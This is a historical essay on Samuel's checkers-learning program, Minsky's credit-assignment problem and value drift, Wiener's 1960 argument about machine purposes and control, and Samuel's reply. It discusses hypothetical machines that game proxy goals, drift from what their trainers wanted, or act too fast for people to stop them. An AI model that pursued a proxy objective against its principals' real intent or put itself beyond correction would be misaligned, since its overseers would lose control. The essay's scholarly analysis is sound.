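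Samuel wrote in the 1959 paper that if the program could look far enough ahead, it would only have to check whether the machine was still in the game, a wording he credited to McCarthy. It usually can't look that far, so it checks whether one side has won pieces and, if the piece count doesn't settle the matter, whether one side has a better position. So the program mostly works towards substitutes for winning, and a better position is itself a substitute for winning pieces.

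### Rote learning

In Samuel's simpler learning method, the program saved positions from its games together with the scores it had worked out for them. If the program always looks three moves ahead and its search ends at a saved position, the saved score already reflects a search three moves deep, so the program has in effect looked six moves ahead. It saves the new score and may build on it in a later game.

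The method needs a lot of storage, so Samuel had the program delete saved positions that grew too old. Each position's age went up at intervals and was halved whenever the program used the position. At the time of the paper, the program had kept about 53,000 positions.

With this method, the program could score positions correctly and still fail to finish a won game. Two kings against one is a winning position almost wherever the pieces stand. Once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every move it considered led to another of them, and the scores gave it no basis for choosing the move that finished the game. It could move its kings about indefinitely. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move between the present position and the scored one. The program then took the quickest route when it was winning and the slowest when it was losing. Samuel called this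 a sense of direction and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed for lack of it.

For the tests of rote learning, Samuel chose the evaluation function himself. Its four terms were piece advantage, denial of squares to the opponent, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. He had compared several versions by how well their preferences matched masters' moves in published games. With this fixed function and a growing memory of stored positions, the program learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many stored positions to improve its middle game noticeably.

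### Adjusting the weights

In the more ambitious method, which Samuel called learning by generalization, the program changed its own evaluation function. He supplied 38 features in addition to piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. Some came loosely from checkers experts, and he had found others more or less by accident. He could not define some other expert concepts well enough to program them.

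The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted the weights in its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead when the game stopped, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because Alpha had probably reached a formula that small adjustments could not improve.

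To adjust its weights after a move, the program has to judge whether its formula was right, but it has only the formula to judge by. Samuel pointed out this "logical difficulty" and used look-ahead to get around it. A crude formula is more reliable when the program applies it to positions further along, because by then some of the consequences have appeared on the board. The program therefore scores a position directly with the formula, scores it again one turn later by looking ahead, and subtracts the first score from the second to get a difference Samuel called delta. If a position first scored 5 and the later search gives 12, delta is +7, and the formula had presumably undervalued the position.

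Features that counted in the machine's favour should then have had more weight, and features that counted against it less. If delta is negative, the reverse holds. The program keeps a running record, for each feature, of how well the sign of its contribution has agreed with the sign of delta:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they do not, and C is the correlation. If C is 0.40, N is 32 and the signs agree, C rises to about 0.42. N starts at 16 and increases in steps to 256, so that early results don't change C too much and recent games still count later. The program gives the largest weight to the feature with the largest correlation and scales the others accordingly. If C becomes negative, the weight changes sign, and the program begins to treat the feature as a weakness instead of a strength. A feature that repeatedly has the lowest correlation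 goes to the back of the reserve list, and another takes its place.

In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 features ranked first at some point, and two of them returned with their signs reversed. Alpha played extremely poorly for the first seven games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people called it a better-than-average player. After Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six in a second series of 28. The two learning methods had nearly opposite strengths. The generalizing program played weak openings and a good middle game, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

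Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who programmed it. The program learned this quickly partly because it started with the rules, the sense of direction and the list of features, though it had to learn whether each feature was good or bad and how much it mattered. Wiener used Samuel's result in his 1960 argument.

### The term outside the learning

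Piece advantage was the only term whose weight the learning procedure could not alter. The program computed it separately, counting a king as worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel explained that the experimenter had to fix its sign, because it was in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would have made it better at that game.

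Samuel therefore decided what counted as winning, and the program learned only which features of a position to treat as signs of it. It could learn to give more weight to control of the centre than to an advanced piece, but it could not have learned to rank losing above winning, however many games it played.

The division is less neat than this suggests, because piece advantage is also only a sign of winning. Under the rules, a player wins when the opponent can't move, and Samuel remarked in a footnote that people wrongly suppose the aim is to capture every piece. The program tested for immobility separately from the weighted sum. If the sign of piece advantage had been reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces even with this test unchanged, presumably because its search reached the end of the game too rarely for the test to matter much. The program's play depended more on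 piece advantage, the fixed substitute, than on the definition of winning.

In a footnote, Samuel gave another reason for keeping piece advantage fixed. The learning procedure adjusts the formula to make a position's score match the score the program later gets by looking ahead. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would match perfectly, because that number never changes, but it would contain no information about who was winning. Requiring the formula to include piece advantage rules this out. Captures change the score whether or not the rest of the formula predicted them, so the other features can reduce the mismatch only by helping to predict captures.

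This footnote is probably the clearest early description of a learning procedure that could meet its own standard perfectly and still fail at its job. Samuel treated this as a technical flaw with a technical solution, which was reasonable for checkers. He could fix one term by hand because everyone agrees on the rules and any player knows that having more pieces is usually better. His list of requirements for a suitable problem had already excluded activities whose goal people cannot state.

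### Credit for a win

A program that learned from wins and losses alone, without delta, would face what Minsky called the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the new field. A game of checkers or chess involves a vast number of decisions but ends in a single result. If the machine wins, some of its decisions were good, others made no difference, and a few were probably mistakes that the opponent didn't punish, but the result alone doesn't show which were which. Minsky quoted Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw carried enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

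Sharing credit equally among all decisions works only if they are more or less independent. Minsky illustrated the failure with a program by R. M. Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and favoured the individual instructions that had occurred in successful ones. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction that is useful in one program may be useless in another, so Minsky thought credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

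Minsky argued that for complex problems, programmers have to define success "in some rich local sense". Newell proposed rewarding the subgoals that lead to a goal. Samuel's delta does something similar by giving the program a result to learn from at every move, a technique Minsky called novel. It reduced the problem of assigning credit but did not solve it. In the first series of games, the program gave too much credit to positions that allowed spectacular moves and too little to the quiet earlier positions that had prepared them. Samuel partly corrected this by comparing scores over a longer run of moves when the differences were small, though he admitted that credit might now go to positions too early in the game.

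Local measures of success make learning possible, but they also give the machine more things to aim at besides the goal. Someone who wants a chess program to learn faster might reward it for each piece it captures. The program would then get feedback many times in a game, but some of it would be wrong, because good players sometimes sacrifice a piece to win.

Minsky thought Samuel's program was the outstanding example of a game-player that matched average human ability, but he doubted that learning by gradual statistical adjustment should be central to AI. He wrote that the more intelligent a learner is, the more often it should be able to draw a definite conclusion from a single experience, such as rejecting a hypothesis or changing a goal. Many of his colleagues in symbolic AI also preferred explicit conclusions to adjusted weights, so Samuel's program, the period's best example of a machine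 that learned part of its own standard of evaluation, was somewhat outside their main interest.

### When a sign misleads

Samuel reported that in the first series "the program was frequently fooled by bad play on the part of its opponent". A positive delta can mean that the formula undervalued a position, or that it valued the position correctly and the opponent then blundered. The program could not distinguish these cases, so it credited the improvement to features that happened to be present when the opponent blundered. A high score based on those features does not indicate a good position against an opponent who doesn't make that mistake.

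Samuel made the program respond more cautiously to favorable results. When delta was negative, it still adjusted all the features that had contributed to the score, but when delta was positive, it adjusted only some of them. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its formula, because a single win might have been luck. He did not claim that these changes guaranteed the best choice of features and weights.

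The rules of checkers protected Samuel to some extent, because a game eventually ends and shows which player judged it correctly. Minsky considered a more autonomous learner without this protection. At first, a trainer rewards it, and the trainer only has to recognise success, not know how to solve the problem. The machine also has a device that learns which events usually accompany reward and produces its own reward signals when they occur. A machine trained with praise, for instance, might come to treat the praise itself as a reward, and then anything that tends to precede praise.

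Minsky wrote that if the early training was realistic, the machine should eventually be able to manage without the trainer. But he saw an obvious danger that "the values of the system may drift" to a state that no longer serves it. The machine can learn from signals it produced itself, and he thought stabilising this loop was a profoundly difficult problem. He meant the values a machine attaches to situations, and did not discuss human values here. Still, his machine could drift away from what the trainer wanted by repeatedly learning from its own substitutes for reward. Samuel had ruled out this possibility for checkers by keeping one term fixed.

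### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the first anthology of AI research, asked Samuel for the best game his program had played. So Samuel challenged Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut, to play against the program, and in 1962 it won. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls Nealey the Connecticut state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country.

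Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, disputes this in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not become state champion until 1966, four years after the game, and he did not enter the major national events. Schaeffer and Lake write in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996) that the highest level he reached was the class below master. IBM's magazine had called him one of the nation's foremost players, but IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a self-described "checkers master".

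The moves support Schaeffer's view. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was even until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last piece off the back row and let the machine have a king without getting anything in return. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row, which gave Nealey a chance to draw. Samuel praised this move in his notes as a masterstroke. Nealey missed the chance and later wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending.

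Samuel had stopped his program from drawing conclusions from a single win, but journalists and scientists concluded from this game that computers had mastered checkers. People repeated the claim for decades, and AI researchers mostly moved on to chess. In the rematch, played by mail, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. Schaeffer and Lake record that the program then lost all eight of its games in 1965 against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury. Samuel reported a slightly better result against Hellman, with four losses by mail and a draw in one hurried game over the board. Schaeffer's team eventually solved checkers, as Grayson (2007) reported in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

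In his 1967 paper, Samuel wrote that the program still could not outplay masters and still depended on a list of features that people had written. He had consulted some of the world's best players about the list, but they mostly could not put what they knew into words. By then he had replaced the weighted sum with tables that could represent how features interact, and he was training the program on published games, assuming that the masters' moves were the best ones.

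In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that the tables had not lived up to his hopes. Even players who were not masters had found some of the program's basic limitations and could lead it into positions it handled very badly. He wrote that the program had been given the experts' moves but never the thinking behind them.

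## Purpose and desire: Wiener's argument of 1960

Samuel's paper came out in July 1959. Norbert Wiener cited its checkers program as evidence that people could lose control of machines they had built, in a lecture on 27 December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Much of the four-page paper is about games. Near the end, Wiener warned that people who use machines they cannot stop had better be sure what purpose they have given the machines.

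### Why a switch is not enough

Wiener disputed the popular opinion that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that it therefore always stays under human control, with people able to change its policy at any time. Many people had dismissed Butler's warning about machines on these grounds. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, and could exceed the limitations of their designers.

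Wiener's evidence was Samuel's checkers program. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play (Samuel had reported 8 or 10), it could beat the person who programmed it, and that it could use unforeseen tactics. He concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is true of individual moves, but Samuel could still end a game at any time, and learning could not change the program's goal. Samuel published a reply to Wiener in Science later in 1960.

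Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but his next premise was that this might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or even generations. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than people, as long as it is faster at the task. People may then react too late to stop it, just as a driver who brakes too late hits the wall even if the brakes work.

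Learning adds to the delay. Samuel's program already adjusted its own weights, and a more advanced machine might also judge which earlier games are still relevant, as a chess expert does when a style of play goes out of fashion. Wiener thought that as programmers automated more of these judgements, designers and operators would no longer effectively understand how the machine reached its conclusions.

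He then argued that control requires information as well as a switch. People with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they can't stand up, because their bodies send back no signals about their position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch can't control a machine without information about when to use it. Wiener made the point again in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, where he answered "But can we?" to a claim he had often heard, that learning machines pose no new danger because we can turn them off when we feel like it.

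Wiener's last premise is that two very different agencies working together will get poor results if one has told the other only part of the purpose. He concluded from his premises that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener demanded certainty about the purpose only from people who cannot interfere with the machine. Someone who can watch a machine and stop it can give it a rough purpose and correct it along the way. But people who are unsure of the purpose should not start a machine they can't stop. Since Wiener expected communication with machines to be incomplete, people will seldom be sure. His argument therefore supports keeping the means to intervene at least as strongly as it supports stating purposes better.

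The premise about learning matters less to Wiener's argument than its place in the article suggests. A machine with fixed rules and a badly chosen purpose could also run too fast for anyone to stop it. Learning mainly means that no one can assume the designer would have foreseen the trouble.

### The cases

Wiener thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would need experience to learn from, but humanity would probably be extinct before anyone had collected enough from real nuclear wars. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a game needs rules that define victory. If these rules differ from what a country really wants, more practice would only make the machine better at winning by the rules, and it may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything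 else, including the nation's survival.

In another example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener told this story to illustrate machines that outpace people, but six months is a long time, and the unsold stock would have been easy to notice. The owner seems to have lacked information about the market more than time to react. A better purpose, such as making only as many bottles as customers would buy, would have prevented the bankruptcy, but so would checking the orders every month.

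The apprentice in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" uses magic to make a broom fetch water and then can't make it stop. His problem is the reverse of ataxia, because he can see that the room is flooding but has no way to turn the broom off. When he breaks it in two, both halves keep fetching water. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

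In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a talisman grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works brings him exactly that sum, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The father did want the money, but it didn't occur to him to add that his son should survive. The problem is that omission, not speed. McCarthy's goal of being at the airport also leaves such conditions unstated.

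The father also has two more wishes with which to correct the first. He uses one to wish his son back and, when something he does not want to let in knocks at the door, he uses the other to send it away. The paw grants both as literally as it granted the first. Being able to give a machine a new instruction is therefore of limited use if the new instruction leaves out as much as the old one did.

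Wiener's remaining tale, from the *Arabian Nights*, does not fit his argument. A fisherman opens a sealed bottle and frees a genie that has sworn to kill him. Wiener listed this with the stories in which magic grants wishes too literally, but the genie understands the fisherman and means him harm. Wiener did not explain in the article how a machine would come to intend harm.

Wiener moved rather quickly between three kinds of failure: people state the purpose wrongly, they intervene too late, or the machine comes to dominate them. A wrongly stated purpose does little damage if someone notices and stops the machine in time. Slow reactions matter less if the purpose is right, because there is usually less need to stop the machine. Wiener's conclusion is about cases where both faults occur together, and the war machine is his clearest example. The two faults also need different remedies, since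 thinking harder about what counts as winning will not help people react faster, and even with better instruments they cannot tell that their definition of winning is wrong unless they know what to compare it with.

Domination is separate from both. The bottle factory ruins its owner without dominating anyone. A capable servant could take over every decision in a household and still fulfill the master's wishes exactly.

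### Intelligence and obedience

In a short passage headed "Man and Slave", Wiener wrote that slavery is contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His only evidence was a remark that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He added that as machines operate at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw, domination by machines, comes nearer.

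This doesn't follow from the rest of the article. Slaves have interests of their own, and a more intelligent slave can pursue them better at the master's expense. Wiener did not explain where a machine would get interests of its own. Most of his other examples even suggest the opposite. The broom and the monkey's paw are about as subservient as anything could be, and they are dangerous because they do exactly what people told them to do.

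A weaker claim does follow. If the owner can't understand the machine's reasons in time to assess them, the owner can only accept or reject its recommendations. If these are usually good, the owner will usually accept them, and the machine will largely determine what the owner does, even though it has no wish to rule. Some Greek slaves may have dominated their masters in a similar way, because they were the only people in the house who knew what to do.

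The claim also depends on what "subservience" means. Intelligence conflicts with following orders to the letter, because an intelligent servant notices when an order defeats its own purpose. But intelligence helps a servant carry out what someone actually wishes, since it takes intelligence to work out what that is. A very intelligent machine might therefore be a good servant even if it were bad at following orders. Whether it would be a good servant depends on its objective, which Wiener discussed at the end of the article.

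### Earlier versions of the argument

Wiener had held many of these ideas for a decade. In 1949 he wrote an essay called "The Machine Age" for The New York Times. The newspaper never printed it because Wiener was travelling when the editors asked for a copy of his first draft, and he gave up the project. A scholar found the second draft in the MIT archives in 2012, and the journalist John Markoff published excerpts. The essay already includes the monkey's paw and the warning that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. Wiener also wrote that any independence we give to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

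*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener's popular book on cybernetics, was more concerned with the people who own machines. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, quotes Wiener's description of the first edition as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. Wiener meant organisations where all orders come from above and no answers go back. Heims found the revised edition of 1954 more philosophical and less political, but owners are still the main danger in it.

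In the revised edition, Wiener discussed a review of *Cybernetics* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. As Triclot (2010) recounts in *La machine à gouverner*, the review appeared in Le Monde on 28 December 1948 with a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Dubarle imagined a computer that would collect data on markets and public opinion, predict how people would behave, and make the state the best-informed player in every situation. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a person or group would use it to control everyone else. He also counted armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines, made of flesh and blood, which give wrong answers when asked the wrong questions.

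In 1954 Wiener advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, but in 1960 he wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer. The progress of machines probably explains part of this change. In 1954 he had thought it too early to design a chess machine that learned, but by 1959 Samuel's checkers program was beating its programmer.

Wiener also changed his mind about what learning does. In the 1954 edition he compared decision-making machines that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because they are completely literal-minded, and those that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges them to make the decisions we would have made. The psychologist Steven Pinker reads the passage about the genie as a warning about value alignment. In 1961, however, Wiener described learning machines as literal-minded too. The later description fits Samuel's program better, because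 the program learned how to win but did not learn what counted as winning.

The older view is still partly right, because a designer might leave the task itself open to learning. In the 1954 text Wiener distinguished between constraints, which fix some part of a machine's behaviour, and preferences, which only make that behaviour more likely. If the designer of a chess machine leaves the rules of chess out of the constraints, the machine may learn "without notice" to do something else entirely. A constraint would prevent this, but if the designer wrote down the wrong task, it would also prevent the machine from learning a better one.

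Wiener's idea of "know-what", also from this book, does not appear in the 1960 article. He wrote that Americans had plenty of know-how but not much ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about its mechanism and hardly at all about the music. The father with the monkey's paw knows that his son matters more than £200 and only fails to mention it. A machine that understood him better could have helped, but someone who lacks know-what has no settled purpose for the machine to understand.

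### Automation and the push button

Wiener's article appeared when many Americans were worried about automation and nuclear war. The historian Sungook Hong, in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), treats it as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. He reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years. Optimists expected automation to free workers from drudgery, while pessimists expected it to put them out of work or turn those who remained into parts of the machinery.

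According to Hong, a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to call them back before they reached the point of no return. A president facing a missile attack would have a few minutes to decide how to respond, and nobody could recall a missile after launch. Wiener had this sort of machine in mind when he wrote about actions too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene.

But most public fears were about machines breaking down. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a small component burns out at an American command centre, setting off errors that end with a hydrogen bomb on Moscow. The strategist Herman Kahn thought a nuclear war was most likely to start by accident, such as through a false alarm or a mechanical fault. After nearby test launches made their automatic garage doors fly open, some residents of Pomona, California, worried that the doors might launch guided missiles.

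Wiener's war machine does what its programmers specified and destroys the country anyway, so more reliable parts would not help. He returned to this problem in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, and Wiener considered such failsafe devices useful and perhaps necessary. But they protect only against dangers that someone has already recognised, and he thought recognising a remote threat to the whole human race in advance would take a very careful study of society.

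During the Second World War, Wiener worked on the mathematics of predicting an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft guns. After the war, he refused to share his work with people building guided missiles. In a letter reprinted with *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he had to take responsibility for who received his ideas.

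On 24 February 1964, less than a month before Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report published an interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* The magazine had also asked Robert Fano, who directed MIT's large computing project, about the danger of computers. Fano compared a computer to a knife, which people can use to eat or to kill and which nobody would think of banning. The comparison is fair if the worry is about malicious users, but it works less well for Wiener's cases, because a knife does not keep carrying out an instruction that its owner has come to regret.

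In the interview Wiener emphasised human laziness more than he had in 1960. He thought talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to Tin Mike". If people allowed machines to become smarter than they were, he said, the result would be suicide rather than murder. He also returned to the overproducing factory, this time as an economic problem. He said automation made it easy to build a plant that could produce more than the whole market could consume, and he thought this was no longer compatible with laissez-faire. When the interviewer asked about jobs, he said society could no longer value people by the work they did.

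In war, he wanted systems to show people what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and "when not to push the button". Predicting the results of an attack is a factual matter, in the sense of Simon's distinction between factual and value premises. Advising against the attack also requires a standard for which results are unacceptable, so somebody would again have to decide what standard to put into the machine.

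### Stating the purpose

In the 1960 article, Wiener told readers to be quite sure that the purpose was right but gave no method for getting it right or checking it. His closing advice concerned science, which he described as the opposite case, a process so slow that an individual scientist sees only a small part of it. He wrote that scientists cannot assume that science serves human ends or that it is best to use new powers as fast as possible. He wanted them to use their full imagination to examine where these powers may lead.

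In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener was more specific about what a correct purpose would require. If people train a machine on war games, the "values of winning" in the games must match the values they hold about a real war. This came close to the later idea of value alignment. He also warned that the machine would not share the emotional compromises that allow people to call destruction a victory. A general can declare that a war was worth it after losing half the population, but a machine that learns from the general's scoring rules will treat that loss as acceptable in advance.

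Wiener took this argument further in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that as engineers become better at achieving human purposes, they will have to get used to formulating them. People had got away with understanding their purposes poorly, he argued, because their techniques were too weak to achieve those purposes fully. People normally get what they want through feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if necessary. If engineers build this feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

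He also described why people might avoid this work. Some admirers of machines, whom he called gadget worshippers, want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device they don't fully understand but believe to be objective. He compared them to a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody has to know who fired a fatal shot. In the 1964 book, Wiener also returned to his older worry about owners. His 1960 formula requires a machine to have the purpose "we" desire, and a dictator whose machine did exactly what he wanted would meet it. In the book, Wiener called the use of great powers for base purposes "sorcery".

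The closest thing to a method in the book is a human critic. Wiener's example is a machine that learns to translate. It needs some measure of a good translation, which means either a complete set of rules or someone who can recognise a good translation without them. He considered a mechanical test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates it back, and an English speaker compares the result with the original. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that left the English text unchanged would pass it.

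Wiener doubted that linguists would be able to write a complete set of rules in the foreseeable future, so he proposed that an expert translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises, as a schoolteacher does with pupils. The machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course, though the translation office would still employ a trusted expert. The expert could also step in earlier, choosing among several versions of each sentence offered by the machine. Wiener recommended a similar arrangement for medical diagnosis. He expected that a machine that completed diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

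Under this proposal, nobody has to write down the whole purpose in advance, because experts can often recognise good work without being able to define it. Samuel had met the same difficulty when master players could not put what they knew into words. But the method works only if the critic can recognise a bad result and has time to reject it. A translator reading a draft usually meets both conditions, but a president has only a few minutes to respond to a missile attack. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides use atomic weapons, and Wiener ended the chapter by reminding readers that atomic warfare has no experts.

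## Whether a program does only what its programmer intends

On 16 September 1960, *Science* printed Samuel's reply to Wiener, which added "A Refutation" to the title of Wiener's article. Wiener had used Samuel's checkers program as evidence that learning machines escape their makers' control. When Wiener called it a popular mistake to think that only what people put into a machine can come out, Samuel answered that scientists in the field had thought so since the time of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s.

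### Samuel's argument

Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He argued that, unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put into it (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

Samuel argued that a computer does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. In his view, its apparent conclusions are logical consequences of the program and the data. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer also specified. GPS illustrates the point, though Samuel did not use it as an example. When it has to turn one formula into another, it sets itself the subgoal of moving a letter from the left side to the right. Nobody entered that subgoal, but Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote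 the rules that produce it.

Samuel's argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the program being simple. Wiener had ranked machines by level, from those that play by a fixed policy to those that improve the policy with experience, and he saw no foreseeable limit to the levels above. Samuel accepted all this. He granted that a program might change the rules by which it derives its intentions, or change the way it changes them, and that one machine might design a better one. But he argued that a machine could do none of these things until someone had told it how. He concluded that carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, never gives a machine a will of its own.

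Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". He refused to believe the latter. Newell and Simon, who wrote programs as theories of how people think, would have been less reluctant. Human actions could also be mechanical without the will being an illusion, if having a will means having aims and acting on them for reasons.

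Simon made a related point in 1960. He granted that computers can do only what people program them to do, but thought that the usual conclusions didn't follow, because people also act as their biology and experience have equipped them to act. If a woman's ambition to be a surgeon comes from her mother, it is still her ambition. Similarly, tracing a machine's aims back to a programmer does not by itself show that the aims are not the machine's. Nothing about Samuel's checkers program suggests that it had a will, but the origin of its aims can't settle whether it did.

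Samuel allowed one possible exception. Some researchers hoped to connect many simple artificial neurons more or less at random and train them with rewards and punishments, as people train young animals. Nobody would know the internal connections, so nobody could predict exactly what such a net would do, and Samuel granted that this might make it dangerous. He was not worried yet, because the largest nets anyone could build were closer in size to the nervous system of a flatworm than to a human brain. If such nets became practical, he wrote, people would have to look at the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Neural networks have since become practical, and today's leading AI systems are built from them.

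The exception fits oddly with the rest of Samuel's case. A neural net also follows instructions, which tell it how to change its connections after a reward, so by his main argument it should be no more worrying than a checkers program. He seems also to have assumed that programmers usually understand the programs they write.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

People usually associate this view of computers with Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. She warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

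Lovelace's claim is stricter than Samuel's. She wrote of things that we know how to order a machine to do, while Samuel required only that somebody tell the machine how to proceed. Samuel did not know how to order a computer to play checkers better than he did, but he could order it to adjust its weights, and the adjustments led to the better play. His program is therefore consistent with his own claim but is a counterexample to hers, on a natural reading.

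In 1950, Turing discussed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. He pointed out that she was describing one machine, and that its lack of originality did not show that every machine must lack it. In response to the claim that machines never do anything really new, he doubted that people could be sure their own work was new, since it might have grown from something a teacher once said. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do.

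Turing expected the objection that this shows only that he was careless, and traced it to the mistaken assumption that when a fact enters someone's mind, all its consequences arrive at the same moment. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still lose to a good player, even though those rules determine which moves lead to a forced win. Similarly, a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

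Later in the paper Turing proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He had also defined "machine" to include one that works even though its engineers can't satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it by experiment. Turing thus treated building a machine without fully understanding it as a normal way to make an intelligent one, whereas Samuel set this aside in 1960 as a special case.

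### Replies in 1960

Newspapers covered Wiener's lecture and, according to Pessimists Archive, presented him as a new and better educated Samuel Butler. They also covered the opposing view. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline that begins "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". Arthur Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers and had an obvious interest in reassuring the public. That interest is a reason to read his argument carefully, but not to think it wrong.

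The same year, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed the objections to machine intelligence in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. He suggested thinking of intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, on which both people and machines have a place. An aircraft, for instance, can be much faster than a sparrow and much worse at landing on a twig, and it is not much use to ask which of them "really" flies. Armer's proposal makes it easier to discuss how intelligent a program is without first settling whether it thinks. But it doesn't help much with Samuel's claim, because a machine could be very intelligent on any of these dimensions and still only carry out its program.

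### Three meanings of "only what it is told"

Samuel and Wiener failed to address each other's arguments partly because the claim that a machine does only what it is told can mean at least three things.

The claim that a program does only what its programmer intends can mean that the program follows its instructions. This is true of every program on a working computer, including programs that learn, because the instructions for learning are part of the program.

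The claim can also mean that people can foresee the results. As Samuel wrote, they can in principle, since anyone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the same instructions by hand, but in practice the work might take so long that the answer would no longer be useful. He was explaining why computers are useful, but the same point is Wiener's premise that a machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing.

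The third possible meaning is that a program produces results people want. Wiener denied this in 1949, when he warned that machines will do what we ask even when we should have asked for something else.

A program can pass any one of these tests while failing another, as a few cases show:

| Case | Does it follow its instructions? | Did people foresee the result? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
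| A payroll program prints the correct cheques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A timer wakes the household at 6 on a Sunday, because nobody excluded weekends | Yes | No | No |
| Samuel's checkers program moves its kings about in a won game without finishing it | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Samuel's checkers program learns to beat him | Yes | In outline, but not move by move | Yes |

The wandering kings in Samuel's checkers program are evidence from his own work that a program can follow its instructions perfectly without doing what its programmer intends. Samuel added a small penalty for delay because his instructions had left out something he wanted.

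Samuel's refutation defends the claim that programs follow their instructions well, but Wiener had hardly disputed that claim. The broom and the monkey's paw in the stories he used are dangerous because they follow instructions literally. He granted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but argued that they would not understand it in time and that what they asked for would not always be what they wanted.

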